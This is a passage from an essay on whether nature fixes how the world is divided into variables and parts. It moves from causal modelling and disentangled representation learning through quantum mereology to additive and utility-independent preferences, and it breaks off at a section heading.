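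Woodward first defined causation relative to a chosen set of variables. He later removed this relativity from his most general notion of a cause, so that X is a cause of Y if the definition holds for at least one set. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) suggests that this change attracted little attention because people saw it as a harmless way to keep causal relations objective. Even if the change does keep them objective, it doesn't make any set of variables objective. On the later definition, the heater is a cause of the room's temperature because a suitable set exists, but this doesn't make that set better than the set of H and R.

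In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock think it is particularly important for modellers to justify their choice of model, because claims about causes are relative to a model. They describe their own principles for choosing variables as preliminary steps.

### Why passive observation can't fix the axes

Machine learning researchers have a practical version of this question. They want a program that infers the variables behind images of a scene, such as the position and size of an object, without anyone naming those variables. They call a representation disentangled if each number in it corresponds to one of the true variables.

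For continuous variables, observation alone is not enough. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent standard normal variables, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of a pair of values is

(1/2π) × e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

It depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, so a plot of many pairs is a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and define

U = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 and V = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2.

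Rotation doesn't change distances, so u² + v² = z₁² + z₂². It doesn't change areas either, so U and V have the same joint density as Z₁ and Z₂. U and V are therefore also independent standard normal variables.

Suppose a program draws each image from values of Z₁ and Z₂. Another program could take U and V instead, rotate them back to Z₁ and Z₂, and draw the same image. The two programs would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so nobody could tell from the images which pair of variables was used. Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many such pairs.

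Spreading Z₁ and Z₂ evenly between −1 and 1, instead of along bell curves, helps only if the permitted recodings are rotations and other linear changes. The plot of Z₁ and Z₂ is then a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. At the top corner of the diamond U must be 0, so U and V are no longer independent. If curved recodings are allowed, we can stretch each variable separately until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. The result is two new independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, that mix the original two.

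Colour and mark did not have this problem when their four states had unequal probabilities, because recoding the states can only rearrange those four probabilities. Stretching a continuous variable changes its probability density, and can make any uneven distribution uniform.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general version in 2019, in *Challenging common assumptions in the unsupervised learning of disentangled representations*. For two or more independent hidden variables, there are infinitely many ways to mix them all into new independent variables with the same distribution. To test how much this matters in practice, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, six values of each method's main setting, and 50 random starting points for each combination. The setting and the starting point affected the scores more than the choice of method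 did. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without access to the true factors.

Under the theorem, the program can still succeed if it has further assumptions or richer data. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026) lists many later results of this kind. Some methods use the order of events in time, or an additional variable that makes the factors independent once its value is known. Others use interventions. Early versions required knowing which variable each intervention had changed, while more recent theorems cover cases where this is unknown.

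### Learning variables from actions

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues' method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), uses the actions of a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by acting in an environment, to find variables. ACF assumes that most actions directly affect only a few variables, and that the program can also do nothing and watch what happens.

They explain the idea with a desk lamp that has one switch for power and another for the colour of the light. Both may occasionally change by themselves. Let p′ and c′ be the power and colour a moment after an action. If the power switch doesn't affect the colour, the colour has the same probabilities whether someone presses that switch or does nothing. It therefore cancels when we compare the two cases:

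P(p′, c′ | power switch) / P(p′, c′ | nothing) = P(p′ | power switch) / P(p′ | nothing).

The ratio depends on the power alone. The colour switch gives a ratio that depends on the colour alone.

This removes the freedom to rotate the axes. If an agent moves one step to the right on a grid, its horizontal position changes by 1 and its vertical position stays the same. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates change by about 0.7. A program that looks for a set of variables where each action changes as few of them as possible will therefore choose the original axes.

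ACF has to learn this from images of 32 by 32 pixels. A neural network, the encoder, turns each image into a short list of numbers. The training rewards the system for telling an action from doing nothing, for working out which action led from one image to the next, and for recognising the image that really came next. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the encoder then finds the true factors, up to their order and a separate stretching of each, if several conditions hold. For example, every factor must have at least one action that affects it, and in the solution each action may change at most one learned variable. They don't prove that training will reach such a solution, but they conjecture that the comparisons between actions push it in that direction.

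A 2025 preprint tested ACF in three environments. In Taxi, a taxi picks up a passenger on a small grid. In FourRooms, an agent turns and moves through rooms, and DoorKey adds a key and a door. The published version adds Grid2D, where an agent moves up, down, left or right. The table shows how well each learned variable predicts its matching true variable, averaged over five runs. A score of 1 is perfect, and the scores are corrected for correlations among the true variables. GCL is a general method that learns by telling real examples from false ones, DMS looks for sparse patterns of influence, and Markov learns to predict transitions without trying to separate factors.

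| Environment | ACF | GCL | DMS | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2D | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.632 | 0.521 |
| FourRooms | 0.792 | 0.151 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| Taxi | 0.635 | 0.532 | 0.215 | 0.281 |
| DoorKey | 0.494 | 0.402 | 0.220 | 0.128 |

ACF has the best average in every environment, but its recovery is nearly perfect only in Grid2D, where GCL does almost as well. The abstract's claim that ACF "recovers the ground-truth controllable factors" in the three original environments is therefore too generous. In Taxi and DoorKey, the 95 per cent confidence intervals of ACF and GCL overlap. Mixing is also worst in DoorKey, where ACF's strongest link between a learned variable and a true variable it wasn't matched to is 0.709 on a scale from 0 to 1, higher than for any other method.

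The environments explain some of the shortfall. The door in DoorKey stays in one place throughout an episode, so the agent can't change its position and nothing would cause ACF to separate it from other variables. In Taxi, the passenger moves only when the taxi does. FourRooms is difficult because the effect of moving forward depends on which way the agent faces. ACF has its clearest advantage there, while DMS, which assumes one fixed pattern of influence, struggles to learn anything.

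Another test in DoorKey removed parts of the training one at a time. Without the comparison between acting and doing nothing, the score fell from 0.565 to 0.508, and the confidence intervals again overlap. Without the task of recognising the next image, it fell to 0.199. So most of the performance does not come from the comparison, which is central to the theory, although the other parts of the training also use information about which action the agent took.

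The learned variables seem useful. In Taxi, the researchers trained models to predict the results of actions and used them for planning. Plans based on variables designed by experts did best, and plans based on ACF's variables came second. ACF's predictions ranked third in accuracy, behind GCL's.

In every case, the experimenters or others had programmed the true factors into the environment as separate variables for positions, directions and keys. They also supplied the actions, which singled out one set of axes among the alternatives. If the buttons in Grid2D moved the agent diagonally, the same theorem would favour diagonal axes. FourRooms shows a milder form of this dependence, because its agent can turn and so needs a controllable factor for direction in addition to the two in Grid2D. ACF is therefore good evidence that a program can discover which variables its own actions control,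 but it doesn't show that those variables are basic for an agent with different actions.

### Learning variables from sequences

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found separate factors in networks that take no actions. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, learns to predict the next token. Tokens in this experiment were numbers, rather than the words or parts of words that language models use.

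Five hidden processes generated the numbers. Three of them had three hidden states each and produced one of three symbols at every step. The other two came from a model of a small quantum system and produced one of four symbols. The experimenters gave a different number to each combination of the five symbols, which made 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 numbers. The network received only these numbers, without labels showing which ones had, for example, the same first symbol.

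To predict well, the network must track what can be inferred from the past about the hidden processes. For a process with three hidden states, this takes two numbers, because the three probabilities must add up to 1. The two quantum processes also need two each. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

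The separate representation loses no information if the processes are independent given the tokens seen so far, but the network could still use the larger representation. Shai and colleagues also trained networks with 480 dimensions available, more than enough for either representation, to see which one they would learn.

About 100 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's internal activity before training, compared with 11 afterwards. The expected number is 10 if the network tracks the processes separately and 135 if it tracks them jointly. The wider networks gave similar results. The researchers could also recover the right probabilities for all five processes from this activity with a simple linear formula.

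The number of dimensions can't show how the network divides them among the processes, because rotating a ten-dimensional space mixes its directions without changing their number. The researchers therefore varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions in the network's activity changed. At the start of training, the directions for different processes overlapped heavily. By the end, the two main directions for each process were almost at right angles to those for the others. Some overlap remained, since the dimensions for the five processes added up to 14 but together occupied only 12.

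Some of the separation appeared before the first layer of computation, in the table that gives each token its initial list of numbers. After training, this table had about 12 important dimensions, which is the number needed to represent each process's symbol separately. Each three-symbol process needs two dimensions, and each four-symbol process needs three.

The researchers then made the processes depend on each other by arranging them in a chain, in which the symbols of earlier processes changed how later ones behaved. The network still converged to about 10 dimensions. This is consistent with the theory because each token determines all five symbols, so the network can use it to update its probabilities for each process separately, even though one process influences another.

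In a harder test, each token had some chance of being replaced by a random one. If a token's first symbol would be very surprising in a genuine token, the whole token is more likely to be random, so it is also weaker evidence about the second process. This links the probabilities for the two processes, and tracking them separately loses information. At every noise level, up to a 50 per cent chance of replacement, the network's representation first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise it stayed close to that number, and with more noise it slowly gained dimensions, which improved the network's predictions.

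The tendency was weaker in older types of network. A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, also used about 10 dimensions, while one twice as wide used about 16. Joint tracking would have needed 136 in that test.

These results are consistent with the theorem about rotations, which concerns hidden variables that have no structure beyond their independence. Here, each process has its own pattern over time, and a mixture of two processes would generally not evolve independently of the rest, so the sequences contain information about the division into parts. The network's early bias toward few dimensions leads it to use that division even when a joint representation would predict better.

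Here too, the experimenters built the factors into the training data. They also used their knowledge of the factors to find them in the network, by varying one known process at a time and comparing the network's activity with probabilities they had calculated. Shai and colleagues say that finding such factors without this knowledge will require new tools. They consider it plausible that larger models factor their representations in the same way, but the networks they studied were small and learned only from artificial sequences.

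The noise test is also limited as evidence about the world, because the five processes still run separately behind the noise. Random replacement links only the network's probabilities for them. None of these experiments trained a network on a source without separate parts. The networks also first adopted a separate representation even when it made their predictions worse, so finding one inside a network is only weak evidence that the source of its data divides the same way.

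## What physics says about dividing the world into subsystems

If physical law determined how the world divides into parts, the division would be the same for every agent, whatever its tools or training data. Physicists routinely divide the world into particles, fields and regions of space, but the same laws often fit several divisions, even for a system of two particles.

### Two particles on a line

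Suppose two particles with masses m₁ and m₂ move along a line, and the force between them depends only on their separation. Let V(x₁ − x₂) be the potential energy and V′ its slope. Newton's second law gives

m₁ẍ₁ = −V′(x₁ − x₂) and m₂ẍ₂ = V′(x₁ − x₂),

where two dots mean acceleration. Each particle's acceleration depends on both positions, so we can't predict the motion of one without following the other.

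Now describe the same particles by their centre of mass, X = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂)/(m₁ + m₂), and their separation, r = x₁ − x₂. If the masses are 1 and 3 kilograms and the positions are 4 and 0 metres, then X is 1 and r is 4. We can recover the positions from x₁ = X + m₂r/(m₁ + m₂) and x₂ = X − m₁r/(m₁ + m₂), so this is a recoding. Adding the two equations of motion cancels the force. Dividing each by its mass and subtracting gives an equation for r alone:

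(m₁ + m₂)Ẍ = 0 and μr̈ = −V′(r), where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂).

The centre of mass X moves at a constant speed however the separation r changes, and r changes like the position of a single particle of mass μ. If the particles can pass through each other, both (x₁, x₂) and (X, r) are factorizations, because in each pair any value of one variable can occur with any value of the other. We would choose x₁ and x₂ if we wanted one factor per particle, but X and r if we wanted factors that evolve independently.

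Neither rule is better for every purpose. If someone pushes the first particle with a force F, F appears only in the equation for x₁. In the description that uses the centre of mass X and the separation r, F appears in both equations, because the push affects both quantities. Someone who can push particles one at a time therefore has a reason to prefer x₁ and x₂, while an astronomer who only watches a pair of stars has a reason to prefer X and r.

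Looking for parts that evolve independently doesn't always give a useful division either. With three stars, the motion of the centre of mass still separates from the rest, but the remaining variables generally influence one another. In other cases, too many divisions qualify. If a ball on a smooth table is attached to springs that pull it equally strongly towards the centre from every direction, its motion separates along any two perpendicular axes.

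Even the number of particles in a system can depend on how we describe it. *Locality from the Spectrum* (Cotler, Penington and Ranard, 2017) mentions four particles on a line that interact only when they touch. We can equally well describe them as two particles in a plane, although these would interact at a distance.

### Identical particles and Gauss's law

Two labelled particles on three sites have nine possible arrangements. If the particles are identical, swapping them makes no difference, so there are six. If they also can't share a site, as is true of electrons with the same spin, there are three, and because three is prime, the set of arrangements can't be written as a product of smaller sets.

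Physicists usually deal with this by treating places as the parts instead of particles. Each of the three sites is then empty or occupied, which gives eight combinations if the number of electrons can vary. But the operations at different sites are still not quite independent, because adding an electron at one site and then at another gives a quantum state with the opposite sign from adding them in the reverse order.

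Gauss's law is a different kind of obstacle. Under this law, the total electric field through a closed surface is proportional to the charge inside, so nobody can change the charge in a box without changing the field on its surface. A simple counterpart is two squares side by side with a shared edge, which makes seven edges. Each edge is either 0 or 1, and an even number of 1s must meet at every corner. Only four of the 128 combinations obey this rule: all 0s, 1s around the left square, 1s around the right square, and 1s around the outer rectangle.

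The edges are therefore not factors. We can still write the four states as a product by giving each square a variable that is "on" or "off". The outer rectangle is the state with both squares on. The shared edge carries a 1 exactly when one square is on and the other off, so it depends on both variables, like the match between colour and mark.

Cotler and colleagues describe theories of this kind, and theories of electrons, with a "net of observables", which assigns a set of measurable quantities to each region of space. Quantities from separate regions must be compatible, but the state space doesn't have to be a product with one factor for each region.

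### Why two quantum systems are more than a pair of states

In quantum theory a whole can have a state that is not a list of the states of its parts. The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which has two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. Its general state is a superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are complex numbers called amplitudes. Their squared sizes are the probabilities of finding 0 and 1. Two qubits together have the general state

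a₀₀|00⟩ + a₀₁|01⟩ + a₁₀|10⟩ + a₁₁|11⟩.

If each qubit has a definite state of its own, the amplitude of each combination is the product of two separate amplitudes, so a₀₀a₁₁ = a₀₁a₁₀. This is the equal-products test for independent colour and mark, with amplitudes in place of probabilities. Physicists call a state that fails this test entangled. One example is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, for which the left side is ½ and the right side is 0.

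Most states of two qubits are entangled. Specifying the state of one qubit takes two real numbers, so specifying a separate state for each of two qubits takes four, but specifying any joint state of the pair takes six. For thirty qubits, separate states take 60 numbers, while a joint state takes more than two billion.

The descriptions of the parts also leave something open about the whole. There are four entangled states of two qubits called Bell states:

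- Φ⁺ = (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2
- Φ⁻ = (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2
- Ψ⁺ = (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2
- Ψ⁻ = (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2

In all four Bell states, any two-outcome measurement on a single qubit gives each outcome half the time. Someone who knows everything about the two qubits separately therefore can't tell which of the four the pair is in. In a factorization, by contrast, each combination of factor values corresponds to exactly one state.

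For this reason physicists combine quantum systems with a tensor product, which contains pairs of states and every superposition of those pairs. The dimension of a quantum state space, or Hilbert space, is the number of its basic states, and dimensions multiply as the sizes of factors do. Two qubits have dimension 2 × 2 = 4, and a space whose dimension is prime can't be divided into smaller parts. A tensor product structure is a particular way of dividing a Hilbert space into subsystems. A four-dimensional Hilbert space can be divided into two qubits in infinitely many ways, while a set of four states has only three factorizations into two variables.

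### One system with two divisions

Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd, in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, ask how we would decide whether a system with four basic states contains entanglement. They start from the names of the four Bell states, each of which has a letter, Φ or Ψ, and a sign, plus or minus. We can treat the letter as one qubit and the sign as another. Each Bell state then has a definite letter and a definite sign, so all four are unentangled under this division.

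Other states are unentangled in the original qubits but entangled when written with letters and signs. For example, suppose the first original qubit is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and the second is in the state |0⟩. In letters and signs, their joint state is (Φ⁺ + Φ⁻ + Ψ⁺ − Ψ⁻)/2, which fails the test because the products of amplitudes are −¼ and ¼.

Zanardi and colleagues also write that |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩ become entangled under the new division, but this appears to be a slip. These four states are unentangled under both divisions. For example, |00⟩ is (Φ⁺ + Φ⁻)/√2, in which the letter is Φ and the sign qubit is in a definite superposition of its own. In each of the four states, the letter shows whether the original bits match, and the sign qubit is in one superposition if the first bit is 0 and another if it is 1. If the first bit is a colour and the second a mark, the new division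 is the quantum counterpart of replacing {C, D} with {C, G}.

Whether an operation can entangle the subsystems also depends on the division. Exchanging the two original qubits can't entangle them. But the same exchange multiplies Ψ⁻ by −1 and leaves the other three Bell states unchanged, so it can entangle the letter with the sign.

Zanardi and colleagues conclude that the division depends on which interactions and measurements an experimenter can carry out. They require her to control a separate set of operations for each subsystem. Operations on different subsystems must commute, meaning their order makes no difference, and together they must generate every operation on the whole. Sets that meet these conditions determine a tensor product structure. In some proposed quantum computers made from electron spins, engineers find it easier to control the interaction between two spins than to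 control a single spin, which can favour a division like the one into letter and sign. Switching some controls off and others on can change the division while the experiment is running.

This resembles the two cranes, whose controls suited different coordinates for the same yard. But the yard itself didn't depend on the controls, whereas here even the presence of entanglement does. Their argument leaves open how to divide the whole universe. Experimenters and their instruments are themselves subsystems, so we seem to need a division before we can say what they can control.

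### Looking for classical behaviour

Some physicists therefore try to derive the division from quantum theory's other ingredients. This project is called quantum mereology, after the philosophical study of parts and wholes. One of these ingredients is the Hamiltonian, an operator that represents the system's energy and determines how its state changes. Without a chosen division or set of observables, the Hamiltonian amounts to a list of possible energies, called its spectrum.

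In *Quantum Mereology*, Carroll and Singh (2020) look for a way to divide the world into a system and its environment so that the system behaves almost classically. Part of their motivation is the many-worlds interpretation, in which a vector in Hilbert space and a Hamiltonian describe everything, so any division has to come from these. Their first criterion is that some states of the system, called pointer states, should stay nearly unentangled with the environment. Their second is that the quantity that distinguishes these states, such as position, should stay close to a predictable value instead of quickly spreading out.

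A formula from their paper explains why only some states resist entanglement. Suppose the interaction has the form λA ⊗ B, where A is a quantity of the system, B is a quantity of the environment, and λ is the strength of the interaction. If the two start unentangled, the entanglement after a short time t is approximately

2λ²t² × Var(A) × Var(B),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how spread out a quantity is. If the environment constantly responds to the system's position, a system with a definite position has Var(A) = 0 and stays unentangled at first. A system spread over two distant positions becomes entangled quickly.

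For subsystems of given sizes, their algorithm scores each possible division as follows:

1. Find the pair of quantities, one for each subsystem, whose product comes closest to commuting with the interaction. The system's quantity in this pair is the candidate for the role of position.
2. Prepare starting states in which that quantity is close to each of its possible values, with the environment in a standard state.
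3. Calculate how fast each starting state becomes entangled with the environment and how fast the quantity spreads out.
4. Take the larger of these two rates for each starting state and average over the states.

The quasi-classical division is the one with the lowest score.

Most Hamiltonians don't allow such a division. With two qubits, an ordinary interaction has nine terms, and a state that resists entanglement would typically have to satisfy 45 equations with only four adjustable numbers. A Hamiltonian that does allow one is therefore special, which gives the realist some support. But the algorithm selects the division that is best for classical prediction, which someone might consider a human purpose. It also takes the subsystems' sizes as given. And the best division may not be the only good one. *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* (Adil, Rudolph and colleagues, 2024)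 allows for several quasi-classical divisions of a single system with a fixed Hamiltonian.

Zanardi, Dallas and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Quantum Mereology and Minimal Scrambling*, drop the requirement of classical behaviour. They prefer subsystems that retain their information for as long as possible. They prove that over short times, for an ordinary division into two subsystems, this means choosing the division with the weakest interaction between them. The rule sounds similar to Carroll and Singh's but can select a different division. Carroll and Singh cite an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark that the division with the weakest interaction is not the quasi-classical one. The two particles on a line show how this might happen, since X and r don't interact at all, yet people who throw balls at each other keep track of the balls rather than X and r.

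A rule of this kind can also be unstable. *Mereological Quantum Phase Transitions* (2025) reports that at some points a small change in the Hamiltonian greatly changes the division that scrambles information least.

### Local interactions and the energy spectrum

Cotler and colleagues use a different feature of physical laws: most things interact directly with only a few others. They call a Hamiltonian local under a division if it is a sum of terms that each involve only a few subsystems. They ask whether the Hamiltonian's spectrum determines a division under which it is local.

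Most spectra don't fit any local division. Ten qubits have 1,024 energy levels, but a Hamiltonian whose terms each involve at most two qubits has only 436 adjustable numbers, too few to reproduce most lists of 1,024 energies. Most probability distributions don't fit a factorization for the same reason. So it is striking when a system's energies do fit a local division.

Cotler and colleagues argue that a local division, when one exists, is "generically" unique. Their argument combines proof, computation and conjecture. They prove that if one Hamiltonian in a class meets certain conditions and has a unique local division, then almost all Hamiltonians in that class have a unique local division. The class might be all chains of a certain length in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. They then use a computer to look for one such Hamiltonian. For 10 qubits with pairwise interactions,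 their calculation establishes only that almost all Hamiltonians have a finite number of local divisions.

A numerical search tested uniqueness on short chains that follow the same rule at every position, and found no second local division in 1,000 random trials. This is good evidence but not a proof, because a search can miss solutions. The paper inconsistently gives the chain's length as six, seven or ten qubits. The extension to larger systems is a conjecture, and the results don't cover infinite-dimensional spaces, electrons or theories with constraints like Gauss's law.

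"Almost all" also allows exceptions, such as the famous one-dimensional Ising model. In this model, each spin in a row interacts with its neighbours and with an external field. Instead of listing every spin, we can list the last spin and whether each neighbouring pair matches. The Hamiltonian is local in these new variables too, apart from some extra terms at the ends of the row. The spins and the matches have exchanged roles, as the mark and the match of a coloured object can. Physicists often study models with simple, regular laws, so a theorem about randomly chosen laws may not cover them.

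In *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum*, Loizeau and Sels (2024) require only that the parts interact weakly, and they reduce the search for such parts to a problem about lists of numbers. If two parts don't interact, each energy of the whole is an energy of one part plus an energy of the other. For example, the energies 0, 1, 3 and 4 are the sums of {0, 1} and {0, 3}. The energies 0, 1, 3 and 5 can't be divided exactly, because the lowest and highest would have to add up to the same total as the middle two. When no exact division exists, the method finds the two lists whose sums are closest to the energies of the whole and treats the remaining difference as the interaction.

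Even an exact division need not be unique. The whole-number energies from 0 to 5 can be formed by adding each number in {0, 1} to each number in {0, 2, 4}, but also by adding each number in {0, 3} to each number in {0, 1, 2}. Loizeau and Sels leave the question of uniqueness open. They also find that, for the spectra of random matrices, the error of the best division shrinks exponentially with system size. If even random spectra divide this well, a nearly exact division of the world's spectrum would be weak evidence that the world was built from those two parts.

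We can also sometimes estimate the number of parts from the energies. The energies of a system with many independent parts follow a bell curve closely but not exactly. If we rescale them to have mean 0 and variance 1, the average of their fourth powers is 3 for an exact bell curve and about 3 − 2/M for M equal parts with two levels each. A value of 2.98 would therefore suggest a hundred such parts. But this doesn't show what the parts are or how large they are, and an exact bell curve would fit any number of parts.

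### Stoica's objection

The physicist Cristi Stoica argues that none of this can produce the one division that physicists use. He argues against Hilbert space fundamentalism, the view that the Hamiltonian and the state vector determine everything else, including space and subsystems. In *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021), he proposes transforming any candidate division into another that has exactly the same relation to the Hamiltonian.

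For example, two qubits that don't interact have four joint energy states, which can serve as the basic states. A state with amplitude ½ for each of them is unentangled. Reversing the sign of only the last energy state gives a second division into two qubits. The Hamiltonian has the same form under both divisions, because changing the sign of an energy state doesn't change its energy. But under the second division the original state has amplitudes ½, ½, ½ and −½, which makes it entangled. The Hamiltonian therefore can't determine whether the two parts are entangled. The reversal also leaves every score in Carroll and Singh's algorithm unchanged, because the algorithm depends only on the Hamiltonian's form under a division.

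This doesn't contradict the results on locality. Cotler and colleagues explicitly count two divisions as equivalent if the Hamiltonian looks the same under both. So a spectrum may determine that a system is a chain of ten spins with certain forces between neighbours, but not which vector in Hilbert space is the state with all the spins up. Stoica (2026, *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism*) accepts results of this kind as discoveries about the form of physical law, but says that people have widely misread them as deriving a unique division.

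Stoica argues that if we also used the state vector to choose among the equivalent divisions, the result could not describe change. Suppose a fixed rule takes the Hamiltonian and the present state and returns a single division. The transformation that carries an earlier state to a later one leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged, so the rule must return the earlier division, changed by the same transformation. The relation between the state and the division therefore stays the same. For example, if two qubits start in the state |00⟩ and their interaction turns it into a Bell state, a rule that returned the original qubits at the start will later return a division under which the Bell state is unentangled, even though entanglement does change in a laboratory.

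*On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio, 2025) disputes this conclusion. Its abstract calls the theorems of Cotler's group and Stoica only "apparently conflicting". According to Stoica, the paper constructs a unique division and offers it as a counterexample to his theorem. The construction fixes the values of infinitely many quantities that describe how the state is entangled.

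Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, answers that these values leave three options. The values could change over time in precisely the right way, which would have to be specified. Someone could fix them at one special moment and keep the resulting division afterwards. Or they could stay the same at every moment, in which case entanglement would never change. He thinks the first two options amount to choosing the division by hand, and compares this to fixing the mass of the electron and then claiming to have derived it.

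The objection seems right against a rule that must choose a division afresh at every moment using only the Hamiltonian and the state. Physicists normally choose a division once and keep it, which works well, but the special moment used to choose it is then an additional ingredient. A defender could reply that change is only a relation between parts, such as the position of a clock's hand and the height of a falling stone, and that one unchanging state could contain all these relations. She would still need a reason to choose the division into clock and stone over the others that the Hamiltonian treats in the same way.

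Work on the programme continues despite the dispute. *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) takes it as established that the division of space into parts can emerge from spectra, and tries to derive causal order in a similar way. It acknowledges that starting from a Hamiltonian and a state leaves fundamental questions about observers and measurement unanswered.

### From subsystems to everyday variables

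If physicists solve these problems and find a single privileged division, perhaps with one subsystem for each tiny region of space, that would be a major success for the realist, but it would not yet give her a list of variables. A variable is a question with one answer in every state, whereas a subsystem as simple as a qubit can be measured in infinitely many ways, and a definite answer to one question is generally incompatible with definite answers to the others. Carroll and Singh's pointer quantities would help because they identify both the subsystem and a question to ask of it.

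For most purposes, the answers would still be about the wrong things. People care whether a room is warm, whether a friend is healthy and whether there is milk in the fridge. Each of these depends on a huge number of tiny regions, and the regions that matter change when the friend walks into another room. Someone who knew the contents of every region could work out these things, along with countless others that nobody has wanted to know. Even thirty yes-or-no factors determine 2 to the power of 2³⁰ yes-or-no variables, and the factorization singles out only the original thirty.

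In their 2024 paper, Zanardi and colleagues introduce their rule about information with a better everyday example, a solid in a liquid inside a glass beaker. We could divide all this into molecules, but they constantly move and exchange energy, so nobody can follow them without special equipment. People naturally divide it into the beaker, the liquid and the solid, because these mix only slowly. This division has a physical basis, but it is temporary, because the solid dissolves, the liquid evaporates, and after a very long time the glass breaks down too.

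Physics can explain why "is the solid still there?" is a useful question for someone watching the beaker for an afternoon. The explanation depends on how long she watches and how much detail she can see. A chemist who studied the same beaker with a spectrometer for a billionth of a second would have good reason to use other variables.

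## Preferences defined over a list of variables

What someone wants from a beaker partly determines which questions she asks about it. Decision theorists represent wants as preferences between outcomes, and usually describe the outcomes with a list of variables. If someone's preferences fit one list much better than the others, a modeller could use those preferences to choose the variables.

### What a list of variables saves

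*Separability*, a textbook chapter on weighing pros and cons, describes someone looking for a flat who cares only about size, location and price. She might give 1 point to a size of 40 m², 2 to a central location and −1 to a rent of £500, so a flat with all three features is worth 2 points. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she likes more. It is additive if, as here, it is a sum of separate scores, one for each variable.

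An additive utility function takes far fewer numbers to specify than a general one. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and a person's utility function could give each combination a different number. If the function is additive, 20 numbers are enough, one for each answer to each question.

A product also gives "all else equal" a clear meaning. People prefer the cheaper of two flats with the same size and location. Few prefer every cheaper flat to every more expensive one, since a 5 m² flat for £499 is usually worse than a 60 m² flat for £500. If every combination of values is possible, then for any two prices there is a pair of flats that match in everything else.

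### Preferential, utility and additive independence

A set of variables, like a single one, can be preferentially independent of the rest, so that its ranking stays the same whatever values they have. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, write this as

(x₁, y₁) ≽ (x₂, y₁) if and only if (x₁, y₂) ≽ (x₂, y₂),

where ≽ means "is at least as good as", x₁ and x₂ are any values of the variables in the set, and y₁ and y₂ are any values of the others.

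Testing the variables one at a time is not enough to establish additivity. *Separability* gives the example of someone who prefers a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m² if both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat if both cost £400. She may still prefer larger flats, cheaper flats and central flats, all else equal, so each variable can pass the test by itself. But her preference between combinations of size and location depends on price. No additive utility fits her preferences, because it would give two flats with the same price the same score for price, and changing that score couldn't change which flat is better.

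Utility independence applies the same idea to gambles. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) defines a set of variables as utility independent if a person's ranking of gambles over their values does not depend on the fixed values of the other variables. This implies preferential independence, because a sure outcome is a gamble with only one possible result. The converse is false. If someone always wants more money but takes risks with it only when healthy, money is preferentially independent of health but not utility independent of it.

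Decision theorists usually assume that a person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, state that variables X are then utility independent of the remaining variables Y exactly when some utility function for her preferences has the form

u(X, Y) = f(Y) + g(Y) × h(X), with g(Y) always positive.

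Changing Y can raise or lower the utilities of the X-values and widen or narrow the gaps between them, but it can't reverse the preference between any two of them.

Additive independence is stricter. It requires that a person care only about the probabilities of each variable's own values and never about how the variables are correlated. This holds exactly when utility is a sum,

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

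Bacchus and Grove give an example in which utility independence holds and additive independence fails. A person's utility is 5 if she is healthy and wealthy, 2 if she is only healthy, 1 if she is only wealthy, and 0 if she is neither. She always prefers a higher chance of health, whether or not she is wealthy, and likewise for wealth. Two gambles each give her a 50 per cent chance of health and a 50 per cent chance of wealth. In the first, all four outcomes are equally likely, so her expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. In the second, a coin toss gives her both or neither, so her expected utility is 5/2 = 2.5. She prefers the second gamble, so her utility can't be a sum of a score for health and a score for wealth.

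It is nearly a product, however. Adding 1 to each utility gives 6, 3, 2 and 1. These are the products of a health factor, 3 if healthy and 1 if not, and a wealth factor, 2 if wealthy and 1 if not. Bacchus and Grove report that if every set of variables is utility independent of the rest, utility must be either a sum of one function for each variable or a product of such functions plus a constant. For two variables, lecture notes titled *Multiattribute Utility Theory* combine both cases in one formula,

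u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂,

where all the utilities run from 0 to 1. Dividing the utilities in the example by 5 makes k₁ = 0.4 for health and k₂ = 0.2 for wealth, leaving 0.4 as a bonus for having both. If k₁ and k₂ added up to 1, there would be no bonus and utility would be additive.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, because log 6 = log 3 + log 2. The logarithms of 6, 3, 2 and 1 keep the four outcomes in the same order. An additive function can therefore represent her ranking of outcomes that are certain, but not her ranking of gambles.

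### When a ranking can be a sum

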